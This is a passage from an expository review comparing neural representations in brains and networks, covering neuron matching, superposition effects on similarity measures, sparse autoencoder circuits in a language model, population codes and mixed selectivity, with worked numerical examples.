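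Matching has also distinguished models that scored alike on other measures. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with functional MRI responses from four people who each saw 1,000 images three times. When they used regression to predict brain responses from each model, the models scored much alike, and the results did not distinguish the ventral visual stream, which is involved in recognising objects, from two other high-level streams. With soft matching, convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream better than transformers did, and all the models fitted it better than they fitted the other two streams. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince and colleagues (2024) studied selectivity for faces and scenes and similarly found that typical regression-based analyses did not show whether a model's tuning directions lined up with the brain's.

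Functional MRI, however, measures blood oxygen in voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. If voxel axes match between people, cells with similar tuning must be clustered in the tissue, at least on the scale of a voxel. But the cells inside a voxel could still mix features in many ways, so evidence about the axes of individual neurons has to come from single-cell recordings.

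### Single face cells and single model units

The best place to look for such evidence is the face patches of the macaque, small regions of inferotemporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. Le Chang and Doris Tsao found in earlier work that cells there respond linearly to a face's coordinates on about 50 shared axes of a face space. That finding doesn't by itself show that any axes are special, because if a set of neurons responds linearly to position in face space, any rotated version of the set does too.

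In 2021, Irina Higgins and colleagues compared single face-patch neurons with single units of a disentangled model, in which each unit follows one factor of variation in the images. For faces, one unit might follow the turn of the head and another the amount of hair. If brain axes were an arbitrary rotation of these factors, predicting each neuron well would require a combination of units. Zhou and Klindt cite the study as a successful match, consistent with a one-to-one correspondence between model units and neurons.

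This is better evidence for the single-neuron view than agreement between two brains, because it ties the shared axes to factors that a person can describe. But face patches are an unusually favourable case, since they deal with a narrow class of images whose factors are few and vary fairly smoothly. A neuron that follows one factor among faces could also respond to something quite different in other images, which comparisons over face images alone would not reveal.

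### Circuits made of neurons in a language model

Language models are a harder test, since their neurons are especially known for mixed meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units it takes to account for one behaviour, and whether it really takes fewer SAE latents than neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on a standard benchmark of subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

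The procedure ranks units by an estimate of how much each contributes to the preference for the correct verb, and keeps the top k as the circuit. The researchers then replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with that unit's average, which should preserve the preference if the circuit is faithful. They also did this to only the units in the circuit, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit is complete.

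Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the vectors that the MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged axes of MLP neurons explain the difference. This comparison is probably the closest thing to a rotation test in a large language model, because the outputs are the neuron activations multiplied by one more matrix, which mixes them into coordinates that have no nonlinearity of their own. It is less clean than a rotation because the matrix also compresses the activations into fewer dimensions.

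SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits under the usual method for estimating contributions. A more accurate method closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Much of the latents' apparent advantage on this task therefore came from comparing them with the wrong coordinates and from a noisy way of choosing neurons. Neurons also reproduce the layer exactly, while latents leave a reconstruction error to account for.

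None of this shows that each neuron in the circuit has one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects, Korean text and chemical formulas. If the test sentences contain no Korean or chemical formulas, the neuron will be included in the agreement circuit just as a neuron that responds only to plural subjects would. A circuit can be small because few neurons matter for this task, even if those neurons also respond to other things in other text.

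A second experiment has the same limitation, though its results are easier to interpret. The researchers traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high contributions, hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activity of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

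So single neurons can have effects that fit their descriptions. But an automated system wrote those descriptions, and it described one neuron in the "say Austin" group as relating to words ending in "un". That neuron presumably helps to produce "Austin", but nobody would call it an Austin neuron without having seen this question. The 23 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of those with high contributions, and they were chosen because their descriptions were meaningful. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

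### When the same features look different

Matching neurons between systems works best when the systems arrange their features across neurons in similar ways. Superposition makes that less likely, because the same features can share neurons in many different ways. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that these differences in arrangement lower the scores of several standard similarity measures, including some that are unaffected by rotations.

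A small case is enough to see the problem. Let two systems represent the same three features with two neurons each:

- System P has the neurons f₁ − f₂ and f₃.
- System Q has the neurons f₁ − f₃ and f₂.

The values are totals before any ReLU, so they can be negative. In P, the first neuron is positive when only feature 1 is present and negative when only feature 2 is, so a later layer can recover both with a threshold, as long as they do not occur together. The same is true of features 1 and 3 in Q. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks formed such opposed pairs when features first became sparse enough for superposition.

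If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the neurons f₁ − f₂ and f₁ − f₃ have a correlation of 0.5, because they share one of their two features. The neurons f₃ and f₂ have a correlation of zero, so this pairing averages 0.25. The only other pairing averages about −0.71. The neuron-matching score is therefore 0.25, although the two systems represent exactly the same things.

Allowing rotations does not solve the problem. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure that compares the similarities between a system's responses to different inputs, and it gives the same result however the axes rotate. For linear CKA, Liu and colleagues derive

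score ≈ tr(G_P G_Q) / √(tr(G_P²) tr(G_Q²))

where entry (i, j) of G is the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ between the directions of features i and j, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In P, features 1 and 2 have an overlap of −1. In Q, features 1 and 3 do. Every feature has an overlap of 1 with itself, and all other overlaps are zero. The numerator is 3 and the denominator is 5, so CKA is 0.6. P and Q are not rotations of each other, because they put different inputs close together.

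By contrast, two systems R and S have no superposition. Each has three neurons, and each neuron represents one feature. R represents features 1, 2 and 3, and S represents features 1, 2 and 4.

| Pair | Features in common | Neuron matching | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| R and S | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The pair that shares fewer features scores higher on both measures. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations, where pairs with identical features were more compressed and so scored lower than pairs with partly different features.

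The effect can be severe with more features. If two systems each compress n features into m neurons in independent, random ways, their expected CKA is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons. The features may still be recoverable, since Liu and colleagues put the requirement at roughly k ln(n/k) neurons when k features are active at once, which is 46 neurons for ten active features. Two systems could therefore hold the same 1,000 features in usable form and still score as almost unrelated. Larger models tend to score as more alike, possibly because they compress their features less.

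The proposed remedy is to recover the features first and compare those. In simulations with known features, SAEs trained only on the activations restored much of the lost similarity. Liu and colleagues also tested two real vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

The test on real models is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained the two SAEs together, partly to make each model's latents reconstruct the other model's activations. They also used twice as many latents as neurons. Both choices favour the latents, whether or not the models store their features in superposition.

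The theory's most doubtful assumption is that two systems mix their features independently. Liu and colleagues themselves note, as a partial counterargument, that the tuning of cells in early visual cortex and of face cells is strikingly similar across individuals and species. The results of Khosla and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption. If brains and networks tend to settle on similar axes, their scores will fall less than the random case predicts. A high neuron-matching score is then informative because it requires both similar features and a similar arrangement, but a low score doesn't show which is missing.

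This ambiguity affects the finding that transformers match the ventral stream less well than convolutional networks do. Khosla and Williams used each model's penultimate layer. In convolutional networks, that layer normally follows a ReLU. In a vision transformer, it normally comes from the residual stream, where the architecture gives individual coordinates little special status. The transformers may have learned features less like the brain's, or similar features stored along axes that we have no reason to expect to match neurons in the brain.

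## Population codes compared with superposition

Two networks can represent the same features but distribute them differently among their neurons, so recovering one feature usually requires combining the activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Polysemantic neurons are part of a population code in a loose sense, but that sense covers both using many neurons to represent one variable and packing many features into a few neurons. These two arrangements have nearly opposite advantages and disadvantages.

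### One angle in eight neurons

In a population code, a reader recovers a variable from the joint activity of many neurons with different tuning. The standard model, which Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) review in *Information Processing with Population Codes*, gives neuron i the response

rᵢ = fᵢ(s) + nᵢ

where s is the value of the variable, such as a direction of motion, fᵢ is the neuron's tuning curve, and nᵢ is noise that differs each time the stimulus appears. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, distinguish the explicit space of the activities, with one dimension per neuron, from the implicit space of the variables that the activities describe, which has only a few dimensions. To interpret a population code in this strict sense, one has to know what those variables are.

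Take eight neurons whose preferred angles θᵢ are 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees, and leave out the noise:

rᵢ = 1 + cos(θ − θᵢ)

Each neuron gives 2 at its preferred angle, 1 at right angles to it and 0 at the opposite angle. No neuron identifies the angle alone, since a response of 1.87 from the first neuron fits both 30 and −30 degrees. The population vector resolves this. Subtract the baseline of 1 from each response, multiply the result by a unit vector pointing in the neuron's preferred direction, and add up the eight vectors:

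P = Σᵢ (rᵢ − 1)(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) = 4(cos θ, sin θ)

For an angle of 30 degrees, the responses are 1.87, 1.97, 1.50, 0.74, 0.13, 0.03, 0.50 and 1.26. The sum is (3.46, 2), which points at exactly 30 degrees.

In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) applied the three-dimensional version to the motor cortex. Monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight buttons around it. Of 282 recorded neurons, 224 fitted a cosine curve like the one above, each with its own baseline and depth of modulation, and the researchers found no sharply tuned cells. The population vector missed the direction of movement by an average of 15.8 degrees with all 224 cells and 29.7 degrees with 12 cells drawn at random from the same population.

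Adding cells reduced the error, but by less than it would have if the noise in each cell were independent. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of cells, which would have brought the error down to about 7 degrees. Part of the remaining error was probably systematic, perhaps because the preferred directions were unevenly spread or the tuning was not exactly a cosine.

### Redundancy and compression

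The eight-neuron code has far more neurons than it needs just to store an angle. Since cos(θ − θᵢ) equals cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ, all eight responses depend on just two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Apart from the baseline, the responses are given by h = Wf, where W has eight rows and two columns, whereas superposition needs a W with more columns than rows.

The surplus makes the code resistant to noise and damage. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the angle has a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. With only two neurons, preferring 0 and 90 degrees, it would be about 11. If the neuron preferring 0 degrees dies, the population vector for 30 degrees shifts to about 38, but without noise a decoder refitted to the seven remaining neurons still recovers 30 exactly. The triangle of three features in two neurons has no such surplus. Without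 its second neuron, only f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2 remains, and no decoder can tell feature 2 from feature 3.

The same triangle can also describe a population code. In superposition, the three vectors at 120 degrees are the directions of three features in the space of two neurons. Suppose they are instead the preferred directions of three neurons that encode a movement m in a plane. Each neuron's change from baseline is wᵢ · m, and Σᵢ (wᵢ · m)wᵢ equals 1.5m, so the three neurons together represent the movement's two coordinates. Neurons with overlapping preferences make partly repeated measurements of the same movement, which helps against noise, whereas features with overlapping directions interfere with one another.

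Spreading a signal across neurons does not make it resistant to noise if the number of neurons stays the same. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) argues that, with noisy data, a system can detect and count features more efficiently when it represents them locally. Distributed representations are more versatile but need more neurons to perform as well. The noise resistance therefore comes from spare neurons, which a network in superposition lacks because it represents more features than it has neurons.

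### Two angles at once

The standard model assumes that only one value of the variable is present. Cosine tuning fails badly when two are present. The table gives each neuron's change from baseline, and "strength" multiplies that change.

| Preferred angle | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus at 0° | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
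| Stimulus at 90° | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Both together | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | 0 |
| One at 45°, strength √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so a decoder cannot tell from the modulation alone whether there are two angles or one stronger angle halfway between them. Outside information can sometimes help. Zemel and colleagues consider the possibility that a population's total activity signals how many things are present. A decoder given the information that there were two angles, each of strength 1, could recover 0 and 90 degrees. But angles of 0 and 180 degrees cancel completely, and so do 90 and 270, so even this decoder could not tell those pairs apart.

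Bell-shaped tuning handles two directions at once better, because each neuron responds to only a limited range of directions. Pouget and colleagues describe recordings from MT, a visual area whose cells prefer particular directions of motion, while monkeys watched dots moving in two directions at once. Each cell's response was close to the average of its responses to each motion alone. When the directions were more than about 30 degrees apart, activity across the population had two peaks. When they were closer, it had one broad peak centred between them. Yet monkeys and people can see both motions when the directions are only a little over 10 degrees apart. If perception of motion depends on MT, as seems likely, a decoder that estimates a single value cannot fully explain it.

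The proposed extension makes population codes formally more similar to superposition. In it, g(s) is how much of each direction s is present, and each neuron's average response is proportional to the sum of g(s)fᵢ(s) over all directions. This has the same form as h = Wf, but W now has a column for every possible direction and therefore far more columns than neurons.

The overlaps in a population code still differ from those in superposition. The columns for 40 and 45 degrees overlap almost completely because the two motions are nearly alike, while those for 40 and 220 degrees hardly overlap. Confusing similar motions usually does little harm, and a later neuron that has learned to react to 40 degrees will react sensibly to 45. When a network stores features in superposition, two features with overlapping directions may have nothing in common.

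The shape of the tuning curves also limits what later neurons can compute. Any weighted sum of the eight cosine neurons is a constant plus another cosine of θ. By applying a threshold to this sum, a later neuron can pick out one arc of the circle, but not two separate arcs, such as the angles near 0° and those near 180°. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003) explain in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* that evenly spaced bell-shaped curves avoid this limit, because their weighted sums can approximate almost any smooth function of the variable. This flexibility requires many more neurons when there are several variables. Covering every combination of ten preferred values for each of three variables takes 1,000 neurons, while giving each variable its own neurons takes only 30.

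### Thorpe's four codes

Simon Thorpe's 1989 example of sixteen coloured shapes separates the difficulty of covering combinations from a code's other drawbacks. He called the code with one neuron per object local, the code with one neuron for each colour and each shape semi-local, and the dense code highly distributed. A fourth, semi-distributed code uses a small pattern of neurons for each colour and another for each shape, so two particular neurons together might mean green and two others square.

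*Local versus distributed* (2005) argues that the words "local" and "distributed" describe coding strategies poorly, and Olah makes this criticism more specific. In his account, Thorpe's codes differ in two separate ways, not along the single scale from local to distributed that their names suggest. The first is composition, which means representing an object as a combination of features that can also occur in other combinations. The second is superposition.

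| | One feature per object | Colour and shape as separate features |
|---|---|---|
| No superposition | Local | Semi-local |
| Superposition | Highly distributed | Semi-distributed |

People often credit distributed representations with both generalising to new combinations and representing more things than there are neurons. Olah separates these advantages, attributing generalisation to composition and the extra capacity to superposition. A semi-local code can represent a purple triangle that the network has never seen, and a later neuron that reacts to purple will react to it immediately. A highly distributed code has to assign that object a new pattern, which need not resemble the patterns for other purple things.

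The two strategies compete for the same supply of patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so ten neurons can hold only ten such features. If at most one feature is present at a time, 1,023 fit, with one pattern left for "nothing". If at most two can be present, the limit is 44, because 44 features have 991 combinations of two or fewer, while 45 have 1,036. Feature sparsity therefore makes room for superposition by leaving most combinations unused. These limits come only from counting patterns, and a network that has to read its features with simple weighted sums will fit fewer.

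A later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can pick out any set of objects from the local code. The other codes are more restrictive. From the semi-local code, the neuron can pick out green things, squares or green squares, but it can't pick out only black circles and white triangles. The weighted sums for those two objects add up to the same total as the sums for a black triangle and a white circle, so if both of the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one of the second pair must too. From the semi-distributed code, the neuron can detect green by firing only when both of green's neurons are active, but two other colours shown together could activate the same two neurons and cause a false detection. From the highly distributed code, it can still pick out any single object.

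The local code shows why a successful readout is weak evidence for a feature. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, trained to predict some property. In the local code, a probe would detect red by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red objects, but Olah doubts that such a code should count as having a red feature. The same doubt applies to decoding from brain areas.

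### Tiling and curved features

Colours and shapes in Thorpe's example are either present or absent. Continuous variables are harder to describe as directions. A direction suits a quantity that increases from zero, such as contrast, but not an angle, whose values lie on a ring. If every angle counts as a separate feature, the eight cosine neurons represent infinitely many features and seem to be an extreme case of superposition. But they are highly redundant if the whole ring counts as a single two-dimensional feature.

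Brains often represent continuous variables by tiling them. Place cells in the rat hippocampus each fire in one small region of a maze, and the regions overlap so much that many cells fire at any location. Orientation cells in primary visual cortex tile the range of edge angles in the same way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* whether SAE latents tile the continuous variables inside a language model in a similar way.

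They first looked for curves in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 19. They filled a fixed sentence with different values, such as temperatures or years, and used PCA to view the activations. Days of the week formed a ring, years a helix and temperatures a line. Shifting an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly, as when the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "hot" changed gradually along the temperature curve, so the curves are probably not just an artefact of plotting. But sentences that differ in only one value tend to produce a simple shape, so the result does not show how neatly the model separates the variable in ordinary text.

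An SAE could represent such a curve in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve. For the ring in the eight cosine neurons, two latents with values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, plus a constant offset, would be enough. Both latents would be active at nearly every angle. In tiling, each latent covers only part of the curve.

A penalty on active latents can favour tiling. Suppose only one latent may be active at a time, and n latents point at evenly spaced angles around the ring. The error is largest when the angle lies halfway between two latents, where it equals sin(180°/n) times the radius. This is 38 percent of the radius with 8 latents and 10 percent with 32. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the error by cutting the same ring into smaller pieces. This may explain some of the splitting that researchers see in larger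 dictionaries.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data before turning to Llama. They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, they split the shapes into nearly separate pieces. When more could be active, many redundant latents responded to each point, which the researchers call dilution.

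For Llama, they trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times the number of dimensions, and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On average across SAEs and curves, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions a curve occupied. The SAEs had diluted the curves across many latents instead of capturing them compactly or dividing them into clean pieces. Many individual latents responded mainly to part of a curve.

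The tuning curves for years are more complicated than the comparison with place cells suggests. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. This looks more like Thorpe's semi-local code than a row of place fields. Ten latents for digits and twenty for decades could identify any of 200 years, and each digit latent would be useful in every decade. Dilution made the real dictionaries less tidy than this, but composition seems to explain the periodic tuning better than tiling does.

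Another difference is that a place cell is part of the brain, whereas a latent is part of a tool whose training rewards sparse descriptions. The results show that SAEs break up Llama's curves, but not that Llama's own neurons tile them, since the measurements come from the residual stream rather than from MLP neurons. Latents from different SAEs pointed in rather different directions, but their activity on any one curve lined up strongly. The curves are therefore better candidates for properties of the model than the pieces an SAE divides them into.

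Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reassemble the pieces by finding latents that tend to switch on together or exclude one another. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. They describe the method as a workaround because latents with mixed responses make it harder to tell which ones belong together.

### Broad tuning and unrelated meanings

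The idea of a population code is most useful for neurons whose various inputs turn out to be values of one variable. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a clear case, since different neurons prefer different orientations and together they cover the full range. A unit that responds to 1907, 1917 and 1927 looks odd when the years are arranged by date, but they all have the same last digit. Before calling a neuron polysemantic, it is worth looking for a variable on which its inputs are close together.

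Nobody has found such a variable for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Unit 4e:55 may well belong to one population code for cats and another for cars, but that doesn't explain why one neuron belongs to both. The standard theory offers little help because it sets this question aside. Zemel and colleagues point out that many MT cells respond to visual depth cues as well as to motion, and that their theory treats all variables other than the chosen ones as noise. For someone trying to detect cats from 4e:55's activity, its response to cars is noise of this kind, but an account of polysemantic neurons has to explain that response.

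Part of the confusion comes from the usual meaning of a distributed representation, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The first half allows redundancy and the second describes polysemantic neurons, but neither implies compression. To see this, let the eight neurons carry a second angle φ, unrelated to the first, with a higher baseline to keep the responses from going negative:

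rᵢ = 2 + cos(θ − θᵢ) + cos(φ − 2θᵢ)

Every neuron now responds to two unrelated variables. Once the new baseline of 2 is subtracted, the population vector still recovers θ exactly, because the φ terms cancel in the sum. A similar sum with 2θᵢ in place of θᵢ recovers φ. The neurons are polysemantic, but θ and φ do not interfere, and four of the eight dimensions remain unused.

Two more angles would fill those four dimensions, and a fifth would have to overlap with the others. Bhalla and colleagues similarly define superposition for curved features as beginning when the features' dimensions add up to more than the activation space has. A neuron's list of meanings cannot show whether a network has reached that point, because every added angle lengthens the list, even if it causes no interference.

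## Mixed selectivity and the dimensionality of a code

The eight neurons that carry two angles add their response to one angle to their response to the other. Many cortical neurons combine variables in a less orderly way. A cell in prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour, might fire for a picture only if that picture came second in a sequence. Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several task variables. Whether the effects of those variables add together largely determines what a later neuron can compute from such cells.

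### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, use the example of a mouse that smells a fruit on another mouse's breath and later finds two fruits. It tends to eat the one it smelled earlier, since the other mouse survived eating it. Let b be the fruit on the breath and a the fruit in front of the mouse, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. A neuron's average response to the four combinations always fits the formula

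r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

A neuron has pure selectivity if only c₁ or only c₂ differs from zero, and c₃ is zero. It has linear mixed selectivity if c₁ and c₂ both differ from zero but c₃ is zero, so the effects of the two fruits add. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if c₃ differs from zero. Here are three invented cells, with rates in spikes per second:

| Cell | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
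|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

To classify a real cell, Tye and colleagues recommend fitting a regression on a and b alone, then adding the product ab and checking whether predictions improve on trials left out of the fit. A "linear" result is weak evidence that c₃ is zero, because the test can miss a small interaction when few trials were recorded.

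As with selectivity for position, whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure also depends on the variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is a linear mixed cell if these count as two variables, and a pure cell if the variable is the total amount of praise.

Neurons can easily produce nonlinear mixing. If a cell receives inputs proportional to a and b and fires only when their sum exceeds 1, its response is proportional to ab. Dendrites and synapses add further nonlinearities. In models, even random connections produce cells with mixed selectivity. But in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity recorded in monkey prefrontal cortex, and that a network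 whose connections changed with activity matched the recordings more closely.

### Exclusive-or and the third dimension

Representational dimensionality is the number of independent directions that a population's mean responses span across conditions. If a population contains only pure and linear mixed cells, each cell's response is a constant plus a weighted sum of a and b. The four conditions then lie at the corners of a parallelogram, so they span at most two dimensions, even in a population of a thousand cells.

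A linear readout, meaning a later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, divides the plane of the parallelogram with a straight line. There are 16 ways to assign "fire" or "don't fire" to four conditions. A line can produce 14 of them:

- firing always or never (2)
- firing for exactly one condition (4)
- firing for all conditions but one (4)
- following a or b, or the opposite of either (4)

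The two it cannot produce are exclusive-or, firing when a and b differ, and its opposite, firing when they match. The mouse needs the second to decide whether to eat. A weighted sum fails here for the same reason it could not pick out black circles and white triangles from Thorpe's semi-local code.

A single neuron that responds to ab solves the problem. It gives 0 in three conditions and 1 in the fourth, which lifts one corner out of the plane and turns the parallelogram into a tetrahedron with three dimensions. A plane can separate the corners of a tetrahedron in any way, so the readout can now compute all 16 functions. For exclusive-or it uses the weights 1, 1 and −2:

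| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pure and linear mixed cells miss two of the 16 functions of two binary variables, and the share they miss grows quickly with the number of variables. They support 104 of 256 functions with three variables and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent, with four.

Nonlinear cells also have to differ from one another for the code to reach its maximum dimensionality. Three binary variables a, b and c give eight conditions and up to seven dimensions. Reaching seven requires cells that depend on the interactions ab, ac, bc and abc in different proportions. If ab is the only interaction the cells respond to, the population has at most four dimensions, however many cells it contains.

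More dimensions may also make a code more reliable, which is the subject of *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020). A small calculation makes this plausible. If two variables, a and b, are each 1 or −1, one code can have a neuron for a and a neuron for b, and another can add a third neuron for the product ab. When both codes are scaled to the same total variance, the closest conditions are about 15 percent further apart in the code with the product, so noise is less likely to make one look like another.

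No brain can mix everything, though, because full dimensionality for V binary variables needs about 2^V neurons, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Tye and colleagues point out that tasks rarely require full dimensionality. If 20 variables divide into two groups of ten that never need mixing with each other, about 2,000 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that oscillations and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how cells respond) select which variables mix at a given moment. The neuron counts make some selection necessary, but they aren't evidence for those two mechanisms over ordinary wiring, which the researchers acknowledge could also select the variables.

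### Dimensionality in a monkey's memory task

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) made mixed selectivity a major topic with *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, which reanalysed existing recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures in succession, chosen from a set of four, and had to remember the pictures and their order. In recognition trials, it then saw a second sequence and reported whether it matched the first. In recall trials, it saw three pictures at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The twelve ordered pairs and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

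Many cells responded to a mixture of picture, position and test. Rigotti and colleagues asked whether these mixed responses carried information beyond what each cell's average preferences would suggest. They artificially removed every cell's average selectivity for one aspect of the task, such as the kind of test, and could still decode that aspect from the population. For example, one idealised neuron might respond to b and another to the exclusive-or of a and b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The second neuron's average response is 0.5 whether a is 0 or 1, so neither neuron has an average preference for a. But someone who reads b from the first neuron can work out a from the second. A single linear readout of the two neurons could not recover a.

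To estimate dimensionality, the researchers trained linear classifiers on a sample of the 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two classes, and counted how many succeeded. This count is a useful guide because it rises steeply with dimensionality. By a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965, linear classifiers can achieve under 5 percent of all classifications of 24 points in general position in 7 dimensions, half in 11, and all of them in 23. Counting successful classifications is also better than counting nonzero dimensions. Noise gives real data some variation in every direction, but a dimension only helps a readout if the differences along it are large enough to survive the noise.

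With 237 noisy neurons, too few classifications reached the required accuracy, so Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by resampling, which generated new neurons from recorded ones by relabelling the pictures. For example, a cell that preferred picture A in first position could yield one that preferred picture B in that position. As the population grew, the number of classifications that reached the required accuracy approached the maximum. In a simulated population of purely selective cells, it levelled off far below the maximum.

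The resampling deserves the most caution of any part of the analysis. It cannot create nonlinear mixing, because a pure cell stays pure after relabelling, but it does add diversity by assuming that the brain contains a counterpart for every relabelled cell. If the real cells favoured a few pictures or sequences, the enlarged population would be more varied than the cortex it came from. The estimate is therefore closer to what a large population with such cells could do than to a measurement of the recorded population.

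The result on errors has less of that weakness, because it compares two sets of trials under the same procedure. Dimensionality fell sharply on trials where the monkey made a mistake. The nonlinear part of the responses had weakened, but a decoder could still identify the pictures about as well as on correct trials, so the neurons had not simply lost the memory. This links mixed selectivity to behaviour, though only by correlation, since a lapse of attention could both lower the dimensionality and cause the error.

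Experiments that silence neurons come closer to a causal test. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports on mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward, which is an exclusive-or problem. Disrupting a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas impaired the mice, mainly when they had to combine the two cues. Some neurons in this network were active for only one of the trial types, and a relatively small number of them represented the reward's direction accurately. But silencing an area removes its purely selective neurons along with its mixed ones. A decisive experiment would remove only the interaction from the neurons' tuning, which current methods cannot do.

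### Discrimination and generalisation

Separating similar conditions lets a readout respond to them differently, but it can also keep the readout from generalizing across them. A readout can compute all 16 functions of a and b from a local code, which has one neuron for each combination of the two. If it is trained to report a using only trials where b is 0, it learns a positive weight for one neuron and a negative weight for another. Both neurons are silent when b is 1, so the readout then performs at chance. With one neuron for a and one for b, a readout trained on the same trials also works when b is 1.

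Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi studied this trade-off in 2013 in a model whose mixed neurons receive random connections from several sources. The main variable was the fraction of inputs that each mixed neuron responds to. When this fraction is small, different inputs activate mostly different neurons, which helps discrimination. As it grows, similar inputs share more neurons, which helps the readout respond consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best fraction was close to 10 percent.

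The fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, is structured much like this model. Its roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells receive mixtures of odour signals, and only a few respond to any given odour. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers the extreme in which a single Kenyon cell responds to each odour. The fly could then represent only about 2,000 odours, and would miss an odour whenever the cell for it failed to respond. It would also gain nothing from having smelled a similar mixture before.

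Random mixing does face this trade-off, but a structured code can largely avoid it. Suppose a third neuron joins neurons a and b and responds to exclusive-or at half strength, giving 0.5 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The four conditions then form a tetrahedron, so a linear readout can compute all 16 functions of a and b. A readout trained to separate a = 1 from a = 0 when b is 0 can use the difference between the two responses, (1, 0, 0.5), as its weights and the midpoint of their weighted sums, 0.625, as its threshold. When b is 1, the weighted sums are 0.25 for a = 0 and 1 for a = 1, so the same readout still classifies a correctly.

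| Code | Functions available | Does a readout of a trained at b = 0 work at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 14 of 16 | Yes |
| One neuron per condition | 16 of 16 | No |
| a, b, half-strength exclusive-or | 16 of 16 | Yes |

Raising the third neuron to full strength would bring the new conditions exactly to the threshold, and strengthening it further would reverse the answers. Weakening it would make generalisation safer but exclusive-or harder to read through noise. The compromise therefore depends on how strong the nonlinear responses are relative to the linear ones.

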